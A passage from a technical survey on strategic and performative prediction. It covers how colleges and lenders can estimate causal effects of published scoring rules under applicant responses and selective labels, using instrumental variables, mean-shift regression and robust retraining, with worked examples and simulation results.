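Vo and colleagues tested the formula on simulated applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds. Each college admitted the top half of its applicants. The table shows the average college GPA of the first college's students under three sets of weights, with standard errors in parentheses. For a fair comparison, the researchers scaled the formula's weights to the length of the estimated causal parameters and shortened the regression weights if they were longer.

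| Second college's weights | First college uses the formula | First college uses ordinary regression | First college uses causal parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second college | 2.530 (0.006) | 2.511 (0.006) | 2.511 (0.006) |
| Formula | 2.529 (0.028) | 2.507 (0.029) | 2.506 (0.029) |
| Ordinary regression | 2.561 (0.028) | 2.546 (0.029) | 2.545 (0.029) |
| Causal parameters | 2.560 (0.029) | 2.546 (0.029) | 2.544 (0.029) |

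With one college, the formula's advantage is only 0.019 grade points, but it is probably real, since it is about 2.2 standard errors if the runs were independent. With two colleges, the advantage is between 0.014 and 0.023, smaller than the standard error of each figure. The formula is ahead in every row, as the theory predicts, but these results are weak evidence of a dominant strategy. The standard errors of the differences, which the table doesn't report, could be smaller if all the rules were tested on the same simulated applicants.

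The single college did equally well with regression weights and causal parameters, so it had no selfish reason to learn the causal parameters that a regulator would need. It can estimate its own best weights by publishing many different rules and regressing its students' average grades on the weights. That is easy in a simulation, but a real college that changes its rule once a year would need many years. If it has rivals, it can use only years when they kept their weights the same.

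The researchers also tested the formula when their assumptions fail. Base performance in the simulations was not fully linear in the weights, yet the formula still did best. When they varied the effects of effort randomly between applicants, its performance generally declined but stayed at least as good as that of the alternatives. These tests measured the college's results, so they don't show how many applicants would get worse under the college's preferred rule or how well the proposed regulation would protect them.

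## Estimating causal effects from selected applicants

Ordinary regression gives wrong estimates of the causal parameters $\theta^*$ because applicants have unrecorded advantages. But the college's published rule is one cause of the scores, so the college can experiment by changing the rule. These experiments are fairly simple if the college sees every applicant's outcome, and much harder if it sees outcomes only for the students it admits.

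### Changing the rule as an experiment

Miller and colleagues proved a limit on what a decision maker can learn from observational data alone. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, get around this limit by having the decision maker publish different rules and see how people respond.

In one method for finding the rule that raises outcomes most, the decision maker first publishes a rule with no weights, then a rule with a weight of 1 on each covariate in turn. A college with two scores needs three rounds. Suppose the average college GPA of all applicants is 2.5 with no weights, 2.5 with weight on the SAT alone and 3.0 with weight on high-school GPA alone. The SAT rule adds nothing and the GPA rule adds 0.5, so the college should put all its weight on high-school GPA. It can learn this without knowing how applicants prepare.

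The result is the effect of rewarding a covariate, which can differ from the effect of the covariate itself. In one of the paper's examples, a car insurer sees whether customers own a car and whether they have a motorcycle license, but not how defensively they drive. Having a license and driving defensively each improve a customer's accident record by 1 unit, and owning a car has no direct effect. But people who buy a car drive 2 units more defensively to protect it, and people who learn to ride a motorcycle become 2 units more reckless. Rewarding car ownership therefore improves the accident record by 2 units, while rewarding the license worsens it by 1 (1 − 2 = −1). An insurer that wants fewer accidents should reward car ownership and penalize the license, although the causal parameter is 0 for car ownership and 1 for the license.

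To estimate $\theta^*$ itself, Shavit and colleagues assume that the decision maker sees every covariate that affects the outcome. Without confounding, ordinary regression is already right on average, and a well-chosen rule only makes it more precise. This doesn't help the college, whose problem is the unrecorded advantages.

The decision maker also predicts outcomes less accurately while it experiments with rules. Shavit and colleagues consider their methods most suitable where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term credit. In the first method, the choice of each rule doesn't depend on the results of the others, so a decision maker can save time by testing them on separate groups at once.

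### The published rule as an instrument

Harris and colleagues deal with unrecorded advantages by treating the published rule as an instrumental variable. This requires three conditions:

1. The rule affects applicants' scores.
2. It affects their outcomes only through those scores.
3. It is independent of their backgrounds.

The first two conditions hold by construction in the admissions model. The college can satisfy the third by choosing its weights without regard to who is applying, for example by adding small random changes to a reasonable rule. Putting more weight on the SAT in years when it expected a weak pool would violate the third condition.

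The insurer's rule fails the second condition because it also changes how defensively people drive. Using the rule as an instrument would produce an estimated effect of 2 for car ownership, when the true effect is 0. Harris and colleagues therefore recommend their model for settings like admissions, where applicants can't easily change the hidden factor, such as family background.

The method is called two-stage least squares. With $\gamma = 1$, applicants' average scores and outcomes under the weights $\theta$ are

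$$E[X \mid \theta] = E[B] + \Omega\theta, \qquad E[Y \mid \theta] = E[B^\top\theta^* + O] + \theta^\top\Omega\theta^*$$

where $\Omega = E[\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top]$ describes how strongly scores respond to the weights. The college first regresses scores on the published weights, which gives an estimate of $\Omega$. It then regresses outcomes on the same weights, which gives an estimate of $\lambda = \Omega\theta^*$. Finally, it calculates $\hat\theta = \hat\Omega^{-1}\hat\lambda$. The weights have to vary in enough different directions for the college to separate the scores' effects.

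In the earlier example with one covariate, $\theta^* = 0.5$ and background advantages make $E[O \mid B] = 0.5B$. Suppose baselines have a variance of 1, each unit of effort raises the score by one unit, and the college randomly shows half the applicants a weight of 0.2 and the other half 0.6. The second group's scores are 0.4 higher on average, and its outcomes are 0.2 higher. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives the correct effect of 0.5. An ordinary regression of outcomes on scores in the same data would give about 0.98, because most of the variation in scores comes from applicants' backgrounds.

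$\Omega$ is an average, so the method still works if some applicants find it easier than others to raise their scores, as long as a given score has the same effect on everyone.

Harris and colleagues prove that if the weights vary randomly with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, the error after $T$ applicants is at most of order $1/(\sigma_\theta^2\sqrt{T})$. Halving the variance doubles this bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many applicants, so a college that makes only tiny changes to its weights needs far more data. In their simulation with 5,000 applicants, the estimates approached the true values at about this rate, while the error of ordinary regression stayed at about 0.05 points of college GPA for every 100 SAT points.

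### Why selection breaks the instrument

All of this assumes that the college sees every applicant's outcome. But admission is a collider, so among admitted students the rule is associated with $B$ and, through $B$, with $O$. The third condition therefore fails when the college sees only their outcomes, even if it chose its weights at random.

For example, suppose half of all applicants have a baseline SAT score of 1 on some common scale and the rest have 0. The same is true of high-school GPA, and the two scores are unrelated. Background advantages add 0.4 to the college GPA of applicants with the higher SAT baseline. As before, $\theta^* = (0, 0.5)$, and a weight of 1 on either score leads everyone to raise that score by 1. The college admits half the applicants, choosing at random when it publishes no weights and taking the highest scorers otherwise.

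| Published weights (SAT, GPA) | All applicants: average scores | All applicants: college GPA | Admitted: average scores | Admitted: college GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.50 |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.50 | (2, 0.5) | 2.70 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 3.00 | (0.5, 2) | 3.25 |

With data on all applicants, two-stage least squares gives the correct answer, (0, 0.5). With data on only admitted students, the SAT appears to have an effect of 0.20/1.5, or about 0.13. The SAT rule admitted only people with background advantages, and the apparent effect of the test comes from those advantages.

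Vo and colleagues found the same problem when they added selection to the simulation of Harris and colleagues. Two-stage least squares recovered the true parameters when the college saw the outcomes of a random quarter of applicants, but converged to wrong values when it saw the outcomes of the quarter with the highest predictions. In their own simulations, the error grew as the college became more selective. They also considered treating admission as part of the treatment, alongside the scores, but this doesn't help because the college's data still reflect the unobserved influences only for people it admitted.

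One solution is for a college to fill some places by lottery, as with the random quarter, and apply two-stage least squares to the lottery winners alone, since their backgrounds don't depend on the weights. If a college won't hold a lottery, it needs another way to keep $O$ from changing with the rule.

### Mean-shift regression

*Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (2026) divides research on selection bias into two broad approaches. One uses the conditional independences that selection implies, and the other, which includes Heckman's method, models the selection process explicitly. Vo and colleagues instead choose pairs of rules under which selection produces the same bias, so that subtracting one result from the other removes the bias. They call this method mean-shift linear regression.

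The college must select by rank. In the paper's definition, an applicant's chance of admission equals the share of applicants with predicted outcomes no higher than their own, so someone at the 90th percentile has a 90% chance. The method also works if the college admits a fixed share from the top of the ranking. The college publishes weights $\theta$ in one round and $k\theta$ in another, where $k$ is a positive number other than 1. Doubling both weights, for example, makes every predicted outcome more sensitive to the scores but leaves the scores' relative importance unchanged.

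The proof has three steps. First, if everyone has the same $\gamma$ and $\mathcal{E}$, an applicant's predicted outcome is

$$X^\top\theta = B^\top\theta + \gamma\,\theta^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta$$

The last term is identical for all applicants, so ranking them by reported scores is the same as ranking them by baselines.

Second, multiplying the weights by $k$ multiplies each $B^\top\theta$ by $k$, which doesn't change anyone's rank. An applicant with a given baseline therefore has the same chance of admission in both rounds. If the two applicant pools are alike, the admitted classes have the same distribution of baselines. They also have the same distribution of $O$, because admission depends on $O$ only through its association with $B$.

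Third, average outcomes in each round are $E[X \mid W=1]^\top\theta^* + E[O \mid W=1]$. Subtracting one round from the other cancels the last term:

$$E[Y \mid W=1; k\theta] - E[Y \mid W=1; \theta] = \big(E[X \mid W=1; k\theta] - E[X \mid W=1; \theta]\big)^\top\theta^*$$

The admitted students still have more advantages than other applicants. But they have the same advantages in both rounds, so only the change in scores can explain the change in grades.

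Each pair of rounds gives one equation, and the college needs at least as many equations as it has scores. Suppose again that each unit of effort raises one score by one unit, and that $\gamma = 1$ and $\theta^* = (0, 0.5)$. The college knows the changes in scores and grades but not $\theta^*$.

| Original weights | Doubled weights | Change in average scores | Change in average college GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
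| (0.4, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |

The two equations are $0.4\theta^*_1 + 0.2\theta^*_2 = 0.1$ and $0.2\theta^*_1 + 0.4\theta^*_2 = 0.2$. Doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves $0.6\theta^*_1 = 0$, so the SAT has no effect and high-school GPA has an effect of 0.5. With more than two pairs, the college regresses the changes in average outcomes on the changes in average scores.

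A college that admits 3,000 students a year could measure these changes fairly precisely. If the unexplained part of students' grades has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.013 for each change in average GPA and about 0.05 for each estimated effect. But the experiment takes four admissions rounds, and a college with ten scores would need at least 20 rounds.

Doubling the weights must also make applicants work harder without changing how the college ranks them. In the model, this happens because applicants care about the size of their predicted GPA. If they care only about getting in, they have no reason to respond to doubled weights, and the college's equations reduce to 0 = 0. The college could motivate them by offering larger scholarships to applicants with higher predictions. But the money might improve grades directly, for instance by letting students work fewer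 hours at a job, and the college would then attribute that improvement to the scores as well.

### Testing a rule without knowing the causal parameters

The regulator's proposed condition was that applicants' responses to a college's rule must raise their real outcomes. Vo and colleagues note that the college can adapt their method to estimate $\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$, the direction of improvement, without first estimating $\theta^*$. If no other college changes its rule, the change in average outcomes is

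$$(k-1)\,\gamma\,\theta^\top\mathcal{E}\mathcal{E}^\top\theta^*$$

When $k$ is greater than 1, this is positive exactly when the rule satisfies the regulator's condition. A regulator can therefore check a particular rule with only one pair of rounds, by seeing whether admitted students' grades rise when the college scales up its weights.

A regulator relying on ordinary regression might approve the weights (0.96, −0.29), even though they lower applicants' college GPA by 0.14. If the college published these weights at half their size one year and at full size the next, its admitted students' average GPA would fall by 0.07, and the regulator would know to reject the weights.

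This test also allows for hidden changes in behavior like those of the insurer's customers. If preparing for an exam made students more disciplined, for example, the measured change would include that improvement, while an estimate of $\theta^*$ would wrongly attribute it to the exam score. The test still needs the same assumption about equal responses, though, because it depends on the ranking staying the same.

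### Several colleges

A college with rivals can't ensure on its own that its two classes are comparable. It can admit the same kinds of people in both years by rescaling its weights, but some of them will enroll elsewhere, and the rivals' rules affect which ones.

Suppose a college admits 100 applicants in each of two years. Each year, 50 have high SAT scores and background advantages worth 0.4 grade points, and the other 50 have strong school grades and no such advantages. In the first year, a rival selects on the SAT and attracts half of the high-SAT group. In the second year, the rival selects on school grades and attracts half of the group with strong grades.

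| | Enrolled with high SAT scores | Enrolled with high school grades | Average background advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 25 | 50 | 0.13 |
| Second year | 50 | 25 | 0.27 |

The class's average GPA rises by about 0.13 because of who enrolled, more than the 0.1 change the college was trying to measure in the first pair of rounds above. The college sees its new students' scores, so it can account for those, but it can't see their advantages.

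Vo and colleagues propose a cooperative protocol to prevent this. All the colleges select by rank, and in the same pair of rounds each one multiplies its own weights by a positive number. Both the weights and the multiplier can differ between colleges. An applicant with a given baseline then has the same chance of each combination of offers in both rounds. Vo and colleagues assume that an applicant's choice among colleges depends only on which ones made offers, though it could also depend on the applicant's background if it did so in the same way in both rounds. Each college therefore enrolls the same kinds of students in both rounds, and the earlier identity holds at every college, with that college's own causal parameters.

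Rivals can satisfy the protocol by multiplying their weights by 1, so a college can run the experiment whenever its rivals keep their weights unchanged for two rounds. Applicants who want to attend several colleges respond to all the published rules, so when one college doubles its weights, the scores of students at the others change too. Each rival can use that change to form an equation for its own parameters.

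The simulation results match the theory. When one college admitted the top half of its applicants, the estimates from mean-shift regression approached the true parameters over successive rounds, while those from ordinary regression and two-stage least squares remained biased. The new method's accuracy didn't depend on how selective the college was. Two colleges both obtained unbiased estimates when they rescaled their weights in the same rounds, but not when they followed different schedules. In a test with three colleges and 100 rounds, two coordinated and the third either joined them or kept its own schedule. Joining made the third college's estimates much more accurate and also helped the other two.

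These conditions were favorable because the colleges drew their weights at random from a wide distribution, which often gave the SAT a negative weight and provided very different rules to compare. Few real colleges would publish a formula that penalizes high test scores or change their formula 100 times.

### Unequal responses

Mean-shift regression, unlike two-stage least squares, requires all applicants to respond to the weights in the same way. If some respond more strongly, doubling the weights moves them up the ranking, so the class admitted under the doubled weights is no longer like the one admitted under the original weights.

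Suppose that doubling (0.4, 0.2) lets applicants with private tutors displace 5% of the class. The newcomers' scores are similar to those of the applicants they displace, but their background advantages are worth one grade point more, which is the average gap between advantaged and disadvantaged applicants in the simulations. Average GPA then rises by 0.15 instead of 0.1. When the college solves its two equations, it gets (0.17, 0.42) instead of (0, 0.5), so a test with no effect appears to have a substantial one.

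Applicants respond unequally for several reasons. An applicant with a baseline SAT score of 1580 can gain at most 20 points before reaching the maximum, while someone at 1200 can gain much more. Some applicants never read the formula, and Shavit and colleagues allow for people who ignore it. Without selection, these people only dilute the average response, but with selection they fall behind in the ranking whenever the college raises its weights. In their 2026 paper on off-policy evaluation, Vo and colleagues also found that the model's estimates are biased when people don't respond as it assumes.

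Vo and colleagues (2024) tested how much these departures matter. In one set of simulations, they randomly varied how effectively applicants turned effort into scores. In another, they made the relation between baselines and reported scores nonlinear, with scores leveling off at the extremes. Errors generally increased as the departures grew, but mean-shift regression never did worse than ordinary regression or two-stage least squares. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because both of those methods were already biased in this setting.

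Equal responses also matter for other methods. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) studies a program that accepts people whose predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, when people can alter their records without changing how much they would benefit. If altering records is equally hard for everyone, the program can raise its threshold by a fixed amount and accept exactly the people it would help. If the difficulty varies between groups, in general no single threshold does this for every group. In one example, members of one group can raise their apparent benefit by 0.90 and members of another by only 0.35. A threshold of 0.90 keeps out everyone the program would harm, but it also excludes people in the second group who would benefit by less than 0.55.

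Separate thresholds for the two groups solve Bong's problem. Similarly, a college that can identify groups whose members respond alike could try ranking applicants and comparing admitted students within each group. This won't work if the differences in response depend on something the college doesn't record, such as private tutoring.

### Other assumptions

The two applicant pools also have to be alike. If professors grade 0.05 points more generously in the second year of the first pair, the college gets the same wrong answer, (0.17, 0.42), even if every applicant responds identically. A recession that changes who applies could have a similar effect, and so could rejected applicants who reapply after preparing for the previous year's formula.

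The college could guard against such trends by using many pairs of years and choosing at random whether the larger weights come first. A faster option is to split one year's applicants into two random pools, publish the original weights to one and the doubled weights to the other, and rank each pool separately. A change in grading would then affect both pools equally. Under the model, an applicant would have the same chance of admission in either pool, although those who saw the doubled weights would work harder.

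Linearity matters for interpreting the estimates as well as for the proof. If an extra 50 SAT points help a weak student more than a strong one, a pair of rounds measures the average effect among the students its rule admits. Rules that favor different scores admit different students, so the college's equations may describe different effects, and solving them together may give an estimate that isn't correct for any student. These data also can't show the effect on rejected applicants, which a regulator concerned with all applicants would want to know.

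Harris and colleagues say that before relying on the estimates, researchers need to check in each setting whether applicants know the rule and respond rationally. A college can check part of this from its own records, which include the reported scores of rejected applicants. If all applicants respond equally, doubling the weights should shift the distribution of scores without changing its shape. If the distribution spreads out or bunches up, that is evidence against equal responses. The check isn't conclusive, because applicants could respond differently and change places while the distribution keeps its shape.

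### Whether rivals would coordinate

The three-college simulation suggests that colleges would benefit from coordinating, but only if they want accurate estimates of $\theta^*$. A college that cares only about its own students' grades may see little reason to take part, since using the causal parameters gave it no advantage over regression weights in the earlier simulations. During the experiment, it would also have to publish informative weights instead of those that give it the best class.

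Larger weights also burden applicants. In the model, doubling the weights doubles everyone's effort and quadruples the burden of that effort. Moving from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.4) raises the burden per applicant from 0.1 to 0.4, measured in units of predicted GPA, but improves college GPA by only 0.1. Most of the extra effort goes into a test that has no effect on grades, and rejected applicants make this effort too. Halving the weights would give the college equally useful equations with less effort from applicants, although the smaller changes would be harder to measure.

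Vo and colleagues leave the coordination to a benevolent regulator and do not discuss whether competition law would allow rivals to arrange it among themselves. An agreement about when to change admissions rules could make it easier for colleges to agree on whom to admit. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring every college to keep the proportions between its weights the same in both years of designated pairs. Each college would still choose its proportions independently, but in the second year of a pair it couldn't adjust them in response to a rival.

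## Repeated retraining when the population responds and outcomes are missing

A college can refit its admissions formula to the latest records each year. This is simpler than doubling the weights in alternate years to learn what causes good grades, which few colleges would do. If applicants respond only mildly to each new formula, it changes less each year and eventually settles. But a college that sees grades only for the students it admitted can settle on a bad formula even if applicants don't respond.

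### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper describes this influence with a distribution map, which assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of covariates and outcomes that results from using the model. The map covers both strategic responses by applicants and direct effects like that of the interest rate.

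Let $\ell(X, Y; \theta)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly the model $\theta$ predicts one case. Repeated retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, chooses the model that would have done best on the population the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(X, Y; \theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the population that the other model would itself produce:

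$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(X, Y; \theta)\big], \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(X, Y; \theta)\big]$$

The two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In a lending version of their example, suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a good record ($X = 1$) and half have a bad one ($X = -1$). The bank predicts a repayment probability of $0.5 + \theta X$ and uses it to set interest rates. The true probability is $0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2\theta X$, so raising a borrower's predicted probability by 10 percentage points raises the true probability by 2 points.

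If the bank starts by predicting a 50% repayment rate for everyone, 70% of borrowers with good records repay. The bank retrains and predicts 70% for them. This lowers their interest rates, and 74% repay. The next model predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. The predictions converge to 75%, where $\theta = 0.25$ and the model is stable.

The optimal model has $\theta = 0.33$. It predicts that 83% of borrowers with good records will repay, but only 77% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its more extreme predictions make the outcomes more predictable. It also pushes more borrowers with bad records into default than the stable model does. "Optimal" here means only that the loss is low, and a bank that cares about its borrowers would need a loss that counts their defaults as harm.

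Stability also doesn't show whether the bank should use a model at all. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) note in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't include the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't define the effect of deploying one.

In the admissions game, a college is looking for an optimal rule if it works out how applicants will respond and chooses its weights accordingly. If it instead refits its formula every year, it can at best expect to reach a stable rule.

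### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Each quantity limits one step in the chain from an old model to a new one:

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the population moves when the model changes. The distance between two populations is the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one into the other.
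- Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a case moves. A small $\beta$ means that slightly different data give the model only a slightly different push.
- Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is a minimum curvature of the loss. More curvature means that a given push moves the best model less. (The admissions model used $\gamma$ for something else, how much applicants care about the prediction.)

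If two models are a distance of 1 apart, retraining produces models at most $\eta$ apart. With $\eta = 0.5$, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts the delay on a road, and each minute it forecasts deters enough drivers to cut the delay by 0.8 minutes. The delay is then $10 - 0.8\theta$ minutes. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - \theta)^2$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, so $\eta = 0.8$. If the first forecast is 4 minutes, retraining gives 6.8, 4.6, 6.4 and 4.9, and the forecasts converge to about 5.6. If each forecast minute instead cuts the delay by 1.2 minutes, the forecasts go from 4 to 5.2, 3.8, 5.5 and 3.4, with ever larger swings. A stable forecast of about 4.5 still exists, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it.

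A stable model may not exist if the population can change abruptly in response to a small change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever.

If the loss has no curvature, repeated retraining may never settle, even when the population barely responds. Take the loss $y\theta$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome $y$ be $0.01\theta$. The loss is a straight line in $\theta$, so the best model is at one end of the range unless $y$ is zero. A positive $\theta$ makes $y$ slightly positive, so the next model is −1. That makes $y$ slightly negative, so the next model is 1, and retraining keeps alternating between the two. Smoothness prevents a similar problem, in which a tiny change in the data changes the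 gradient sharply.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing, though it can also succeed without them. They simulated lending with data on 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten covariates, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing whether they would default. A variant of retraining that takes one small step per round converged when people responded weakly, although none of the settings they tried met the condition under which they had proved it would converge. When people responded strongly, both this variant and full retraining diverged.

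The theory also shows that a stable model is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ from an optimal one, where $L$ is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. In the interest rate example, cutting the response from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the stable and optimal values of $\theta$ to 0.211 and 0.222. The bound is useful because an optimal model can be hard to find directly. The loss as a function of the deployed model can be non-convex, even if the loss on any fixed population is convex.

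*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* contrasts this approach with models based on applicants' utilities. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the population changes smoothly as the model changes, so they don't need to know what applicants want or how much effort it takes them to change. They also assume that the same model always produces the same population, which fails if applicants get better at gaming a formula the longer a college uses it.

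People usually see a model's decisions or predictions, not its parameters, so measuring their response against the parameters can also be unnatural. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the population depend on the model's predictions. Two neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and applicants would have no reason to respond to them differently.

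### Retraining on accepted applicants

The convergence result assumes that the decision maker sees outcomes for the whole population. Valdrighi and colleagues model bail and medical testing with both population responses and selective labels, and show how badly retraining can go if it uses only accepted cases.

In their counterexample, the population never changes. Ninety percent of applicants have $x = -1$, 10% have $x = 1$, and everyone would repay. The bank predicts a repayment probability of $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and accepts anyone with $\theta x \geq 0$. It must choose $\theta$ between 0 and an upper limit $B$.

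With everyone's outcomes, the average logistic loss is

$$0.9\log(1 + e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1 + e^{-\theta})$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\theta) - 0.1$, which is positive for every allowed $\theta$, so the best choice is $\theta = 0$. The bank then predicts 50% for everyone and accepts everyone. But if the bank starts with any positive $\theta$, it accepts only the applicants with $x = 1$. All of them repay, and the loss on their records is $\log(1 + e^{-\theta})$, which falls as $\theta$ rises. Retraining therefore moves $\theta$ directly to $B$.

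With $B = 3$, the bank now predicts a 95% chance of repayment for the applicants it accepts. It rejects the other 90% of applicants and predicts a 5% chance for them, although all of them would have repaid. Its loss is 0.05 on its own records but 2.75 on the whole population, compared with 0.69 at $\theta = 0$. Retraining again on the same kind of records changes nothing, so the model looks both stable and accurate to the bank.

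This is an extreme case of a fixed cutoff failing to correct itself. It also depends on a very restrictive model, which can't predict a high repayment rate for both groups. Adding an intercept would let the bank fit everyone's repayments if it saw them. But from the accepted records alone, the bank still couldn't determine whether to increase the intercept, which would raise everyone's score, or $\theta$, which would lower rejected applicants' scores.

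### A worst-case loss for rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the covariates of rejected applicants in the training data and replace their missing outcomes with a range. Suppose the bank knows that an applicant with covariates $x$ would repay with a probability between $l(x)$ and $u(x)$. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

$$\ell(x, 0; \theta) + p\,\Delta(x; \theta), \qquad \Delta(x; \theta) = \ell(x, 1; \theta) - \ell(x, 0; \theta)$$

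This is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of the range. Taking the larger of the two values would give a loss with a kink, and Valdrighi and colleagues use a smooth upper bound:

$$\bar\ell(x; \theta) = \ell(x, 0; \theta) + \log\!\big(e^{l(x)\Delta(x;\theta)} + e^{u(x)\Delta(x;\theta)}\big)$$

The loss for accepted applicants is the ordinary one, because the bank knows their outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues call retraining with this combined loss "robust repeated risk minimization."

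The smooth bound assigns each rejected applicant a repayment probability between $l$ and $u$, closer to whichever end gives the model a higher loss. For a rejected applicant with a score of −1 and a range of 20% to 40%, that probability is 31%, just above the middle. If the bank knows nothing and uses a range of 0% to 100%, the probability is 73%, and the loss for this applicant is lowest at a prediction of 50%. With this method, a lack of information therefore makes the model less confident about rejected applicants, unlike the accepted-only model in the counterexample, which became more confident.

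For logistic regression, Valdrighi and colleagues bound how far one robust update can be from the update the bank would make if it knew every outcome:

$$\text{gap} \;\leq\; \frac{R}{\gamma}\,E\big[(1 - W)\,(u(X) - l(X))\big]$$

Here $W$ is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, and $R$ is the greatest length of a covariate vector. The two updates use the same loss for accepted applicants, so only rejected applicants contribute to the difference in gradients, each by at most the width of the range times $R$. Dividing this difference by the curvature $\gamma$ bounds the distance between the models. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$, 40% of applicants rejected and ranges 0.2 wide, the distance is at most $(1/0.5) \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Halving either the rejection rate or the width halves this bound.

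These gaps can accumulate, but retraining also shrinks old errors. If the gap is never more than $\kappa$, the distance to the stable model after each round is at most $\eta$ times the old distance plus $\kappa$. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\kappa = 0.16$ and a starting distance of 1, this bound falls to 0.66, 0.49 and 0.41 in the first three rounds. It approaches $\kappa/(1 - \eta)$, which is 0.32 here. With $\eta = 0.9$ the limit would be 1.6, so the guarantee is weak for a population that responds strongly. The gap must also stay within $\kappa$ for every model the bank might deploy, including those that reject almost everyone.

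### Narrowing the range with earlier acceptances

The bank can narrow its ranges if similar applicants have similar repayment rates. Suppose the rate changes by at most $L_x$ for each unit of distance between applicants. If $L_x = 0.2$ and people at one point repay at a rate of 60%, people half a unit away repay at a rate between 50% and 70%. Each nearby accepted applicant gives such a range, and the true rate must lie where they all overlap. The width of this overlap is at most $2L_x$ times the distance to the nearest accepted applicant.

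The bank can use acceptances from every earlier round. An applicant it rejects today may resemble people it accepted three years ago under a more lenient rule. For a given current model, the bound on the gap can therefore only tighten as the records grow.

Pooling old records in this way assumes that the repayment rate at each $x$ doesn't depend on the rule, which is covariate shift in the strict sense. If the rate does depend on the rule, Valdrighi and colleagues widen each range in proportion to the distance between the current model and the one under which the bank accepted the neighbor. Records from a very different rule then provide little information about today's applicants.

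A bank with a hard cutoff can't learn $L_x$ from accepted applicants alone. It has to either use outside knowledge to set a limit on $L_x$ or accept some applicants at random.

### The lending simulations

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated loan market based on FICO data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The model used each applicant's credit score and race (Black or white), and accepted anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. It was also penalized if the average scores it assigned to the two groups differed.

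After each deployment, an applicant's credit score $c$ changed to

$$c + \varepsilon\,(p(x) - 0.5)\,\sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the true chance of repayment. With $\varepsilon = 50$, someone with a 90% chance of repaying and a predicted chance of 80% gains 16 points. Someone with a 20% chance and a predicted 30% loses 4.5. The simulation thus rewards good borrowers whom the model recognizes, and it doesn't model deliberate gaming.

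Robust retraining had nearly the same loss as a bank that could see every outcome, and its final model was closer to that bank's stable model than any other method's. By the end, the average range for rejected applicants was about 16% to 24%. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, and adding accepted applicants from the two previous rounds barely helped. A method that combined predictions with inverse propensity weighting diverged, perhaps because a hard cutoff rules out overlap.

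In most of these tests the bank knew the true $L_x$, which was 0.15. The table shows what happened when the bank used another value. The last row uses a cautious estimate from 2,000 applicants accepted at random.

| Value of $L_x$ that the bank used | Loss on its own population | Distance to the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.336 | 0.159 |
| 0.1125 | 0.336 | 0.187 |
| 0.15 (true value) | 0.336 | 0.212 |
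| 0.1875 | 0.336 | 0.241 |
| 0.225 | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 0.287 (estimated) | 0.337 | 0.363 |

Too small a value narrowed the ranges, which brought the bank closer to the stable model. The bank can't rely on this, since the ranges may then exclude the truth. The loss hardly changed in any row, so being closer to the stable model made little practical difference here. When the population responded more strongly, a rival method that repeatedly filled in missing outcomes with its own predictions also matched the fully informed bank's loss, although it ended farther from the stable model.

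The simulations probably fall outside the theorem's range. The regularization guarantees a curvature of only about 0.02, and $\beta$ is at least 1, so $\eta$ is below 1 only if a unit change in the model moves the average applicant by less than 0.02 units. With $\varepsilon = 50$, raising the model's intercept from 0 to 1 can move a good borrower's credit score by more than 4 points. The good results are therefore evidence from one simulated market that the method can work where the guarantee doesn't apply.

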